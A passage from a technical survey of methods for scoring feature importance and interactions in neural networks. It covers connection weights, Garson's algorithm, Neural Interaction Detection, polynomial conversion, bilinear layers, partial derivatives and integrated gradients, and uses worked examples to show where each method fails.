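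A smaller comparison by O. M. Ibrahim in 2013 shows how much the methods' scores can differ even when they rank the inputs in the same order. In the blog post *Day32*, csiu (2017) recomputed the scores for four of Ibrahim's seven methods from his published weights for a network with three inputs and four hidden units. The last row below is a further hand calculation from the same weights.

| Score, as a share of the total | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
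|---|---|---|---|
| Connection weights | 9.8% | 69.0% | 21.2% |
| Connection weights times a partial correlation | 5.9% | 76.3% | 17.8% |
| Squared change of the input weights during training | 2.8% | 89.9% | 7.3% |
| Garson, unweighted | 17.9% | 57.2% | 24.9% |
| Garson, weighted | 12.4% | 64.9% | 22.7% |

All five scores rank the inputs in the same order, but input 2's share ranges from 57% to 90%. This is an easy case because all twelve path products are positive, so nothing cancels. The agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy because every score starts from the same input weights. csiu doubts the third score in particular because it depends on the random starting weights and ignores the output weights.

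### The slope behind the score

Why connection weights do well in some simulations and badly in others becomes clearer from the slope of the network. For one hidden layer, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₕ v(h)·s(h)·w(i,h)

where s(h) is the slope of the activation function at the total input that hidden unit h receives. Olden's score is the same sum with every s(h) set to 1.

With linear hidden units, every s(h) is 1 and the score equals the true slope. If every s(h) equals some other positive number k, the score is the true slope divided by k, so the ranking and the signs are still right. The logistic function has a slope of 0.25 at its centre, so the score is four times the true slope when every hidden unit is at that point. An increasing activation function on the output does not change the ranking at any given point, because it multiplies the slopes of all features by the same factor.

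The slope of a logistic unit stays within 10% of 0.25 while its total input is between about −0.65 and 0.65. It falls to 0.105 at an input of 2 and to 0.018 at an input of 4. If the inputs to all the hidden units stay near zero, the connection weights score is accurate, but the network is then close to a linear model and a regression would have given much the same answer.

The formula also suggests why Garson's algorithm can fail on linear data. If a feature has no effect, training pushes the whole sum towards zero, but not each term. Suppose a network has 25 hidden units and an irrelevant feature has path products of equal size with random signs. Their signed sum will typically be about 5 times the size of one product, while their absolute values add up to 25 times that size. For a relevant feature whose products all have that same size and share one sign, both sums are 25 times the size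 of one product. The signed sum is therefore about 5 times larger for the relevant feature, while the absolute sum is the same for both features. Garson's algorithm rescales the weights within each hidden unit, but only after discarding the signs that would let the terms cancel.

In a nonlinear network, the slope changes from one data point to the next, so a global score has to summarise many slopes. The average slope over the data is the same sum with each s(h) replaced by its average. For a ReLU, s(h) is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of the data for which the unit is active. If the inputs are symmetric around zero and the hidden biases are zero, each unit is active for half the data and the connection-weight score is exactly twice the average slope. This can hold even for a strongly nonlinear network. The score can thus fail if the hidden units have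 different average slopes or if the average slope is itself a poor measure of importance.

### Saturated hidden units

Connection weights fail in the first way on the example network in the documentation of NeuralNetTools' *olden* function, if its hidden units are logistic. The sum gives full weight to the paths through unit A, even though that unit's large bias makes it practically constant. The scores of X1 and X2 therefore differ by a factor of 4.4, while the slopes at zero differ by a factor of only 1.2.

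Garson's algorithm is wrong in a similar way. X1's share within unit B is 0.54, which matches the true slopes, but averaging it with X1's share within unit A gives about 0.7 in both forms.

Whether unit A is constant depends on the data as well as the bias. With X2 at zero, X1 would have to be around −8.8 to bring the unit back to the centre of its curve. A standardised feature would hardly ever take that value, but it might be an ordinary temperature in degrees Celsius. The same nine weights could therefore give a misleading score on one data set and a fair one on another, and the analyst could not tell which from the weights alone.

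Saturation probably also explains the misleading scores that Kingston and colleagues obtained on their artificial time series after one round of pruning. The three relevant lags scored 0.87, −1.34 and −0.99, with the right signs and in the right order, but the irrelevant lags 12 and 13 scored far higher. On a plot, the network's predictions nearly matched those of the correct three-lag model, so they can't have depended much on lags 12 and 13. Their large weight products probably ran through a hidden unit that barely responded to its inputs.

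Maier and colleagues describe a partial fix that passes each input weight through the activation function before multiplying it by the output weight. The two hyperbolic-tangent networks of the previous section, which share an ordinary score of 1, get modified scores of 0.997 and 0.1, exactly what they predict at x = 1. But the modified score still omits the bias, so it would not detect a unit that is saturated because of its bias, as unit A is. This score and Ibrahim's product with a partial correlation are both called "modified connection weights", although they have little in common. A more complete fix is to use the actual slopes, as derivative-based scores do.

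### Effects that change direction

The absolute value function shows the other kind of failure. Two ReLUs are enough to build it:

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

The weight products along the two paths are 1·1 and (−1)·1, so x's score is zero even though the output depends only on x.

Connection weights can rank features in the wrong order, as they do for f = |x1| + 0.1·x2 with independent standard normal features. Two more ReLUs compute the second term, since 0.1·x2 = 0.1·relu(x2) − 0.1·relu(−x2). Then x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so by connection weights, x2 is the only feature that matters. But the variance of |x1| is about 0.36 and that of 0.1·x2 is 0.01, so x1 accounts for about 97% of the variance of f.

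Nothing has saturated here, and the score is exactly twice the average slope of each feature. Raising x1 increases the output for half of the data and lowers it for the other half, so its average slope is zero. Correcting the s(h) would not help. An analyst would have to drop the slope's sign before averaging over the data, for example by squaring the slope at each point.

The weighted form of Garson's algorithm does better on this function, giving x1 a share of 0.91 and x2 a share of 0.09. The unweighted form gives each feature 0.5, because each has two hidden units to itself and it doesn't use the output weights. Neither form shows that x2 raises the output or that x1's effect has no single direction.

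Effects like this are common in ecology. A fish species may do best at a moderate water temperature and decline in warmer or colder water. Even if a network has learned this relation perfectly, the connection-weight score for temperature can be near zero, and an analyst relying on it would discard perhaps the most useful variable. If the samples in a simulation contain such relations, a result in favour of Garson's algorithm is not surprising.

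### One function, several sets of weights

A score of model reliance should depend on what the model computes, but different weights can compute the same function. The interaction in the running example is a simple case:

x2·x3 = (x2 + x3)²/4 − (x2 − x3)²/4

A network whose hidden units square their total input can implement this identity with two units. One computes (x2 + x3)² with output weight 1/4, and the other computes (x2 − x3)² with output weight −1/4. The score of x2 is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and that of x3 is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. But (x2 − x3)² equals (x3 − x2)², so reversing the signs of the second unit's input weights swaps the two scores without changing any prediction.

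The main effect of x1 has the same problem, since

2·x1 = (x1 + 1)²/2 − (x1 − 1)²/2

These weights give x1 a score of 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. If we write the second square as (1 − x1)², the score becomes 1, but the function stays the same. All the scores in this table therefore belong to f = 2·x1 + x2·x3.

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection weights, squares as first written | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
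| Connection weights, both negative squares reversed | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Garson, weighted | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Garson, unweighted | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first row, x1 accounts for four fifths of the variance but scores zero, the same as another feature. Both forms of Garson's algorithm give x1 the largest share and treat x2 and x3 alike. They ignore the signs of the weights, so reversing a sign has no effect.

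Very few networks use squaring units, and the more common activation functions are safe from this particular trick. With the hyperbolic tangent, reversing a unit's input weights and bias also reverses its output. The output weight has to change sign to compensate, and the path products stay as they were. ReLU networks are not safe in general, though. For inputs between −10 and 10,

relu(x) = relu(−x) + relu(x + 10) − 10

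The left side is a network with one hidden unit and a score of 1. The right side is a network with two hidden units and a score of −1 + 1 = 0. The slope formula explains the difference. The unit relu(x + 10) is always active on this range, while the others are active only on one side of zero, but the score treats them all the same.

The weighted form of Garson's algorithm is sensitive to rescaling here, as it is with ReLUs. Multiplying the input weights and biases of both x1 units by 10 and dividing their output weights by 100 leaves f unchanged but lowers the weighted share of x1 from 0.67 to 0.02. The unweighted share stays at 0.50, but the unweighted form already failed to distinguish |x1| from a tenth of x2, so the rank it gives x1 here offers little reassurance.

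### Scores from retrained networks

Retraining a network from different starting weights can have a similar effect to rewriting it by hand, which nobody does in practice. In *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, de Oña and Garrido (2014) measured how much the scores vary between retrained networks. Their data came from 858 interviews with bus passengers around Granada, who rated 12 aspects of the service such as frequency, speed and cleanliness. They used networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 30 logistic units and trained each of the 30 architectures 50 times, which made 1,500 networks. The architecture with 6 hidden units had the lowest average error on test data, so they applied four importance methods to its 50 trained versions.

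With connection weights, and even more so with partial derivatives, a variable's relative importance could fall almost anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the starting weights. Two methods that vary the inputs and observe the output or the error were somewhat steadier. The profile method, which moves one input across its range while holding the others fixed, always gave frequency more than 70% and cleanliness less than 50%. Even so, de Oña and Garrido considered single-network rankings too unpredictable under all four methods.

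The 50 networks must have learned functions with different slopes, because their partial derivatives depend only on the function and varied even more than the connection weights. So the spread of the connection weights probably doesn't come only from networks that compute the same function with different weights. Many functions may fit about equally well, since the 12 ratings probably overlap a good deal and there are only 858 passengers.

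De Oña and Garrido's solution is to average the importance of each variable over the 50 networks. The averages gave similar rankings under all four methods, and these agreed with other researchers' earlier rankings from different techniques. Under the profile method, frequency came first, followed by speed, information and proximity, and cleanliness came last. Averaging is a sensible precaution that just needs more computing time, but it removes only errors that differ between networks. If the true effect is |x|, every well-trained network may give x a score close to zero, and the average will then be close to zero too. Agreement between methods also can't replace a comparison with the true importances, which are unknown for this survey, as they were for the trout data.

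Similarly accurate networks can relate their inputs to the output in different ways. Maier and colleagues used networks to predict the turbidity (cloudiness) of drinking water after treatment from properties of the raw water and the dose of alum, a chemical that clears it. Networks with 14, 12 and 1 hidden units had R² values of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.78 on validation data. In the largest network, cloudier raw water led to clearer treated water and more alum led to cloudier water, the opposite of what engineers would expect. Only the network with a single hidden unit behaved plausibly. An importance score that differed between these networks might reflect a real difference in how they work.

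The same data also may not have one true ranking to recover. The turbidity of the raw water alone explains about 19% of the variance in the outcome and the alum dose alone about 7%, but together they explain about 76%. How much of this to credit to each input depends on the target, as with x2 and x3 in the running example. Maier and colleagues find it difficult even to rank the inputs, and they judge the networks by their response curves instead.

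### Present use and conditions for it

Weight-based scores are still used despite these problems. R users can compute them with NeuralNetTools or with validann, which Maier and colleagues introduced. Validann offers Garson's algorithm and both the original and modified connection weights, as well as the profile method and partial derivatives. Maier and colleagues recommend using this mix of methods because none has proved consistently accurate. Outside ecology, researchers have applied weight-based scores to metabolomics, enzyme treatment of dyes and the strengthening of concrete. Zhao and Williamson included them in their 2026 comparison of importance measures.

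Connection weights are easiest to defend for a network with one hidden layer, standardised inputs and effects that mostly run in one direction. The analyst should also run the data through the network and record the average slope of each hidden unit. The score is close to proportional to the average slope of the prediction if these averages are similar, but not if they differ widely. However, anyone who can make this check could also multiply each path product by its hidden unit's recorded slope with almost no extra effort. The plain score therefore makes most sense when only the weights are available, as with Ibrahim's published table. Garson's algorithm might serve as a rough second check when effects may change direction, as long as the analyst knows which form the software uses. Neither score from a single trained network is a good basis for discarding a feature.

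In graph neural networks, connection-weight scores can reflect the graph rather than the data. Researchers train these networks on omics data (measurements of many genes, proteins or metabolites at once), with each gene as a node and known relations between genes as edges. In a common design, every node uses the same weights, each layer mixes a gene's value with those of its neighbours, and the final step averages over all nodes. If each gene enters as a single number and we set every activation slope to 1, as the connection-weight score does, a gene's score is a product of shared weights times a number that depends only on the edges around it. The ranking would then be fixed before training starts, and well-connected genes would usually come out on top whatever the data contained. A final layer with separate weights for each gene avoids this extreme case, but connectivity still affects the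 scores, so an analyst should compare the ranking with that of an untrained network on the same graph.

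## Interactions read from network weights

Garson's algorithm and the connection-weight score give one number per feature and do not score pairs. The weights still contain information about pairs, because two features in a feedforward network can interact only in a hidden unit that both reach.

### Hidden units where features meet

Suppose a network has one hidden layer and no hidden unit receives both x2 and x3. The prediction is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so it splits into a part that does not depend on x3 and a part that does not depend on x2. The two features therefore do not interact, whatever the hidden units' activation function. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu prove the same for deeper networks, where a unit receives a feature if any path of nonzero weights connects them. This holds only for the output before any final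 activation, which would change the scale.

Meeting in a hidden unit is necessary but not sufficient. A unit with a linear activation only adds its inputs, and even nonlinear units can cancel:

relu(x1 + x2) − relu(−x1 − x2) = x1 + x2

Both units on the left combine the two features, but their difference is additive. Tsang and colleagues consider exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network because the weights fluctuate randomly. Approximate cancellation is probably common, though. If a densely connected network fits additive data well, nearly all its hidden units mix features, and the interactions they create must roughly cancel in the output.

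Ecologists had already been looking for shared hidden units by eye. They used the neural interpretation diagram, which Özesmi and Özesmi introduced in 1999 and Olden and Jackson took up in 2002. In this drawing of the network, thicker lines stand for larger weights and the shade of a line shows the weight's sign. The analyst reads features as interacting if their lines enter the same hidden unit. Olden and Jackson looked in particular for weights of opposite sign. This condition is hard to justify, because replacing x2 with −x2 turns relu(x1 + x2) into relu(x1 − x2), so the interaction is equally strong in both if the features are independent and their distributions are symmetric around zero.

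The method does not scale. The radon network described earlier has 66 pairs of features (from 12 features) and 55 hidden units, so the analyst would have to inspect 3,630 combinations of a pair and a unit. Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so the rule, read literally, would make every pair interact. The analyst has to judge which lines are thick enough to count, then find a way to add up the evidence for each pair over all the units.

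### Neural Interaction Detection

Tsang and colleagues replaced this judgement with a formula. They call the method Neural Interaction Detection, which unfortunately has the same abbreviation, NID, as the diagram. For each pair of features it has three steps:

1. Calculate the influence of each unit in the first hidden layer by multiplying the absolute weight matrices above it: z = |W₂|·…·|W_L|·|v|. With one hidden layer, the influence z(h) is just the absolute output weight |v(h)|.
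2. At each of these units, multiply the influence by the smaller of the pair's two absolute input weights.
3. Add the results over the units:

N(i,j) = Σₕ z(h)·min(|w(i,h)|, |w(j,h)|)

The first step multiplies absolute weights, an idea taken from Garson. If the activation function's slope never exceeds 1, as with ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, z(h) is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with unit h.

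The second step uses the minimum because a unit can't create an interaction between two features if either has zero weight, so the strength should be zero in that case. This rules out the maximum and the ordinary average. Tsang and colleagues also approximate relu(a·x1 + b·x2) by the best quadratic function for inputs between −1 and 1. The coefficient of x1·x2 in this approximation is always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller absolute weight. In their experiments, the minimum also recovered more true interactions before the first false one than five other kinds of average did.

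In the two-square network for x2·x3 from the previous section, both hidden units have input weights of size 1 and output weights of size 1/4. Each unit contributes 1/4·1, so the pair (x2, x3) scores 1/2. The units that produce 2·x1 have zero weights on x2 and x3, so both pairs that include x1 score zero. The scores rank the pairs correctly, and reversing the signs inside a square does not change the ranking.

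Changing the sign of the second output weight exposes a weakness:

(x2 + x3)²/4 + (x2 − x3)²/4 = x2²/2 + x3²/2

This function has no interaction, but the pair scores 0.5 because the formula uses only the absolute values of the output weights. The score can also miss an interaction that forms above the first hidden layer. In relu(relu(x1) − relu(x2)), each first-layer unit receives only one feature, so the pair scores zero even though the outer ReLU makes them interact. Tsang and colleagues restricted the calculation to the first layer for speed and found this sufficient in their tests.

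They also train the network so that its weights are easier to interpret. A sparsity penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights, times a small constant, to the training loss. This pushes weights towards zero unless they improve the predictions. In one version, each feature also has its own small network, whose output is added to the prediction. These small networks can capture main effects that might otherwise look like interactions in the shared hidden units. An analyst can apply the formula to any feedforward network, but the published results come from networks trained this way.

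### Test results from 2017

Tsang and colleagues tested the method on ten functions of ten features, built from products, roots, exponentials and other forms. They measured each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Average AUC over ten functions |
|---|---|
| Neural Interaction Detection, with or without separate networks | 0.92 |
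| Additive Groves (compares tree models with and without the interaction) | 0.87 |
| RuleFit (a statistic based on partial dependence) | 0.76 |
| Two-way analysis of variance | 0.72 |
| Hierarchical lasso (a sparse quadratic regression) | 0.70 |

Each method used its own model, so the averages reflect both how well the model learned the interactions and how well the score detected them. The comparison also covers only methods that existed by 2017, although Gao and Sun still used the same ten functions as a benchmark in 2026.

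The two versions of the network have equal averages but differ greatly on individual functions. The separate networks raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996 on one function and lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another. The second function contains √(x8² + x9² + x10²), which three separate parabolas approximate fairly well over much of the data, so the separate networks modeled a real interaction as main effects.

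For groups of three or more features, the method considers only the features with the largest weights at each hidden unit: the top two, the top three, and so on. This avoids checking every possible group but tends to merge overlapping pairs. For example, it often mistakes x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3, which contains only pairwise interactions, for one three-way interaction. In a test where the larger interactions did not contain the smaller ones, about 90% of the pairs it reported were real, but it found only 21% of the real pairs.

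A ranking also doesn't indicate how many interactions to keep. Gao and Sun point out that a high score may reflect noise that the model has fitted. Tsang and colleagues choose a cutoff by adding the top-ranked interactions to an additive model one at a time until it predicts held-out data as well as the full network. For California house prices, adding two interactions closed about 99% of the gap between the additive model and the full network, and the top-ranked one was between longitude and latitude. This procedure shows which interactions help prediction, but it requires fitting more models, so the cutoff doesn't come from the weights alone.

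### Converting a network to a polynomial

Neural Interaction Detection omits signs and biases. An analyst can keep both by multiplying the network out into a polynomial and reading the interactions from its coefficients. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression*, show how to do this for one hidden layer. They replace the activation function g with its Taylor polynomial around zero, a sum of powers that matches g and its first few derivatives at that point. After expanding the powers and collecting terms, the coefficient of xᵢ·xⱼ for two different features is

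β(i,j) = Σₕ v(h)·w(i,h)·w(j,h)·[g″(0) + g‴(0)·b(h) + …]

For a squaring unit, g″(0) = 2 and all higher derivatives are zero. In the two-square network, the coefficient of x2·x3 is therefore 1/4·1·1·2 + (−1/4)·1·(−1)·2 = 1, which is correct. With the two units for x1 included, the conversion returns 2·x1 + x2·x3, the function in the running example. The conversion is also correct for the additive network, where the previous score was wrong.

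| Output weights of the two squares | Function | Neural Interaction Detection | Coefficient of x2·x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 and −1/4 | x2·x3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/4 and 1/4 | x2²/2 + x3²/2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The result is exact only because squaring is a polynomial. For a smooth activation function, the bracket approximates g″ at the unit's bias, so the coefficient describes the network around the point where every feature is zero. The second derivative of tanh is zero at zero, so a unit that computes tanh(x1 + x2) with no bias contributes nothing to the coefficient of x1·x2. The interaction appears instead in the third-order terms, as −x1²·x2 − x1·x2², so an analyst who reads only simple products such as x1·x2 would miss it.

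The single-feature terms match the main effects defined earlier only under certain conditions. If x3 has a mean of 0.5, x2·x3 includes a main effect of 0.5·x2, although the polynomial has no separate term for x2.

Morala and colleagues extended the conversion to several hidden layers in *NN2Poly* (2021) and describe an R package for it in *nn2poly* (2024). The algorithm represents each unit in the first layer as a polynomial, combines these polynomials using the next layer's weights, expands the activation function again, and repeats this until it reaches the output. Each layer multiplies the order of the polynomial, so third-order expansions in four hidden layers produce terms up to order 81. In practice, the user sets a maximum order of 2 or 3. With 54 features, the polynomial still has 1,540 terms at a maximum order of 2 and 29,260 at a maximum order of 3.

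A more serious limit is the range over which a Taylor polynomial is accurate. For the hyperbolic tangent, the series diverges once a unit's total input is more than about 1.57 away from zero. Morala and colleagues therefore scale the features to lie between −1 and 1 and, during training, limit the sum of the absolute weights into each hidden unit, including the bias, to 1. These constraints slow learning. In the package's example, the loss barely moved for about the first 200 of 900 passes through the data. The package can't convert ReLU networks, because ReLU has no derivative at zero.

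One of their tests, which resembles the running example, used 500 data points generated from 4·x1 − 3·x2·x3 and networks with three hidden layers of 100 units. With the constraints, the polynomial closely reproduced the network's predictions, and its two largest coefficients, averaged over ten such networks, were those of x2·x3 and x1. Without the constraints, the polynomial did not match the network well. In the package's example, the data came from 2 − 2·x1 + 5·x2·x3 + 3·x4, and x2·x3 again had the largest coefficient, but several spurious third-order terms also appeared. Morala and colleagues attribute these to relationships that the network wrongly learned.

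In a larger test, a network classified forest types from 54 map-based features. Polynomials of order 1 and 2 assigned the same class as the network in about 99.3% of cases, while order 3 agreed in only 95.3%, because errors in the higher-order terms grow quickly outside the range where the polynomial is accurate. A polynomial of order 1 has no interaction terms, so the network's classifications hardly depended on interactions. Classifying forest types may require few interactions, but the constraints may also have kept the network close to linear. Comparing the polynomial with the network cannot distinguish these explanations.

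### Bilinear layers

The approximation becomes unnecessary if the network multiplies features directly. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together, with no other activation function. With w and u for the two sets of input weights, the coefficient of xᵢ·xⱼ for two different inputs is

Σₕ v(h)·[w(i,h)·u(j,h) + w(j,h)·u(i,h)]

This is exact for inputs of any size. A single unit can represent x2·x3 if one of its sums equals x2 and the other equals x3. The linear term 2·x1 takes one more unit, which multiplies 2·x1 by a constant input of 1.

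A layer with several outputs has a table of pair coefficients for each one. Stacked together, the tables form a three-way array, or third-order tensor. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Lee Sharkey with suggesting in 2023 that this form would make such layers easier to interpret. Large models have far too many coefficients to read one by one, so researchers use an eigendecomposition, which rewrites each table as a weighted sum of squares. For x2·x3, it gives

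x2·x3 = ½·((x2 + x3)/√2)² − ½·((x2 − x3)/√2)²

which is the two-square network again. The combinations inside the squares are the eigenvectors, and the weights in front, ½ and −½, are the eigenvalues. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few squares describe nearly everything the layer does for that output.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) found interpretable structure of this kind in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. It also reports that bilinear layers perform competitively and can replace the usual activation functions. The earlier *Weight-based Decomposition* found that penalising large weights and adding noise during training made the eigenvectors easier to interpret, although this was a qualitative judgement.

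A bilinear layer's exact coefficients describe interactions between that layer's inputs, which may not be the features of the whole model. Inside a language model, for example, the inputs are activations from earlier layers rather than words. Stacking two bilinear layers creates products of up to four inputs, and the number of possible terms grows much as it does in nn2poly. The method also can't explain an existing ReLU network, because the multiplication has to be part of the model from the start.

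For tabular data, Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025), in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, also build the pairs into the model, giving each pair of features its own unit that receives no other input. The prediction is a weighted sum of these units, followed by an output function. On French motor insurance data, the network predicted claim frequencies better than the older statistical models and newer neural networks they compared it with. An analyst can directly plot what the network has learned about a pair, but the unit's output weight is not an interaction score, because the unit may also represent the main effects of its two features. The analyst has to subtract these first, as in Gao and Sun's tables.

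## Importance and interaction from derivatives

The partial derivative of a prediction with respect to a feature is how fast the prediction changes as that feature increases while the others stay fixed. The connection-weight score is this derivative with the slope of every hidden unit set to 1. An analyst who has the data as well as the weights can calculate the derivative exactly.

### Slopes at data points

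A slope is computed at a particular data point, unlike a weight product, which is one number for the whole model. In the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, the slope is 2 with respect to x1, x3 with respect to x2, and x2 with respect to x3.

For a network with several hidden layers, derivatives are calculated with the same chain of matrix products as connection weights, but each path through a hidden unit is also multiplied by the slope of that unit's activation function at the data point. Saturated units have slopes near zero, so they contribute almost nothing.

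A function's slopes are the same however a network implements it. In the two-square network for x2·x3, the slope with respect to x2 is (x2 + x3)/2 − (x2 − x3)/2 = x3. Writing the second square as (x3 − x2)² instead of (x2 − x3)² changes the connection-weight score but not this slope.

To get a global score, the analyst calculates the slope at every row of the data and summarises the results:

| Summary of the slopes | x1 | x2 | x3 |
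|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Root mean square | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The mean keeps the direction of an effect, but opposite effects cancel, so x2 and x3 look irrelevant. The standard deviation measures how much an effect varies, and it is zero for x1, the most important feature. The root mean square combines them, since its square is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. It is the best of the three for ranking, and it also ranks the features correctly for |x1| + 0.1·x2, where connection weights failed. But it has no sign and can't distinguish a steady slope of 1 from one that switches between 1 and −1.

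In *DGSM for interactions*, Roustant traces the mean squared slope to 1995 work by Sobol' and Gresham on sensitivity analysis, where one of its uses is to screen out inputs that have no influence. If the features are independent and standard normal, and f is the best possible predictor, the Poincaré inequality implies that a feature's mean squared slope is at least as large as its conditional importance. In the running example, the two are equal, at 4, 1 and 1. So a mean squared slope near zero is good evidence that the feature can be dropped, but a large one doesn't prove that the feature matters.

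An example in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques Based on Partial Derivatives* (Pizarroso Gonzalo, 2023) shows the difference. The function is x1² + 2·x2 + 0.1·∛x3, with standard normal features. The cube root is extremely steep near zero and nearly flat elsewhere, so the root mean square slope of x3 is small in the sample, while its largest slopes exceed those of x2. Pizarroso Gonzalo proposes plotting a family of averages, from the mean absolute slope through the root mean square to the maximum, and concludes from the plot that x3 should stay in the model. The plot reveals the steep region, but that region is tiny. The x3 term accounts for only about 0.13% of the function's variance, so removing it would barely affect the predictions.

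### The partial derivatives method and NeuralSens

Ecologists call this the partial derivatives method and usually credit it to Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek, who published it in 1995. Zurada and colleagues had given the formulas for networks with one hidden layer in 1994. In 2001, White and Racine turned the mean squared slope into a significance test by estimating its distribution with the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times.

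Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, introduced an R package that computes the slopes and all three summaries. They object to Garson's and Olden's scores because these use only the connection weights, while a slope also reflects the activation functions and the values of the inputs. In their test, the outcome was x1² − 0.5·x2 plus a little noise, and a third feature had no effect. Pizarroso Gonzalo reports the summaries for a network with 10 hidden units:

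| | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −0.005 | 1.945 | 1.945 |
| x2 | −0.486 | 0.067 | 0.490 |
| x3 | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The true root mean squares are 2, 0.5 and 0, so the network's slopes are close to correct. The package can also plot slopes over time. In a model of daily electricity demand in Madrid, the slope for temperature is negative in winter, when cold days increase heating, and positive in summer, when hot days increase cooling.

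Pizarroso and colleagues interpret a standard deviation well above zero as a sign of a non-linear effect. In the running example, this interpretation is correct for x1² but not for x2. With x3 held fixed, the prediction is linear in x2, and its slope changes only with x3. A large standard deviation can come from a curve or an interaction, and first derivatives summarised one feature at a time do not distinguish the two.

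They also claim, too optimistically, that the slopes will be the same whatever the training conditions, as long as the network predicts precisely enough. Adding 0.01·sin(100·x) to a model changes its predictions by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. In the bus survey described earlier, partial derivatives varied even more between retrained networks than connection weights did, so averaging over several networks is just as advisable here.

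Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge two practical drawbacks of the method. The features need a common scale, as they do for weight-based scores. The method also takes longer to compute than Garson's or Olden's score, and the time grows with the size of the network and the data set. In Pizarroso Gonzalo's timings of small networks, however, the time hardly changed with the number of features, and the slowest method tested was an implementation of SHAP, a score based on Shapley values.

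### Integrated gradients

The slope with respect to a feature can be zero at a data point even if that feature is responsible for the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2, the slope is zero even though x is the only feature and the output is 1 higher than at x = 0.

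Their solution, integrated gradients, is a local score that averages the slope over a straight path instead of taking it at one point. The path starts at a baseline b, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and ends at the input x. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t·(x − b)) dt

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

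The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b) for a smooth model. As t increases from 0 to 1, each feature changes at a constant rate, xᵢ − bᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of each feature's rate times the slope of f with respect to that feature. Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(b), and integrating each feature's term gives that feature's attribution.

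With a baseline of zero in the running example, the slope for x2 at position t is t·x3, which averages to x3/2. So x2 receives x2·x3/2, x3 receives the same, and x1 receives 2·x1. At the point (1, 2, 3), where the output is 8, the attributions are 2, 3 and 3. Other baselines give different results:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
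| (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

A feature at its baseline value receives an attribution of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but all three baselines meet that condition. They also recommend that the baseline carry no signal, as a black image does, which would favour the first row if zero means the feature is absent. For a standardised temperature, though, zero means an average day. When no single baseline is convincing, an analyst can average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data.

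The analyst approximates the integral by averaging slopes at evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to get within 5%, and up to 1,000 for a translation model. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output helps check this approximation, but it can't detect a badly chosen baseline.

Multiplying by the distance from the baseline also keeps the attributions from depending on the choice of units. As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains, converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the attributions unchanged, provided the baseline is converted too, since 0 °F and 0 °C are different temperatures.

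The straight path is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that attributions along other paths have the same basic properties, except possibly equal treatment of features with identical roles. If the path in the running example first moves x2 and then x3, all of x2·x3 goes to x3. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats such features equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that uniqueness results of this kind fix the class of methods in advance. Averaging over several paths, for instance, leads to Shapley values, which can differ from integrated gradients. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x1 because it is the smaller value along the whole path, while Shapley values give each feature half. An impossibility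 theorem, covered with the Shapley-based scores, applies to both methods.

### Mixed derivatives as a test of interaction

Integrated gradients split x2·x3 equally between the two features without showing that they interact. Sundararajan and colleagues say that they have not addressed interactions. Detecting an interaction requires the mixed derivative, which measures how the slope for one feature changes as another increases.

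For a smooth function f whose features can vary freely within their ranges, features xᵢ and xⱼ do not interact if and only if their mixed derivative is zero everywhere. If they do not interact, f is the sum of a part without xⱼ and a part without xᵢ. Differentiating by xᵢ removes the second part, and differentiating by xⱼ then removes the first. Conversely, if the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the slope of f in xᵢ does not depend on xⱼ. We can write f as its value at some fixed xᵢ = a plus the integral of this slope from a to xᵢ. The first term does not depend on xᵢ and the second does not depend on xⱼ, so the features do not interact.

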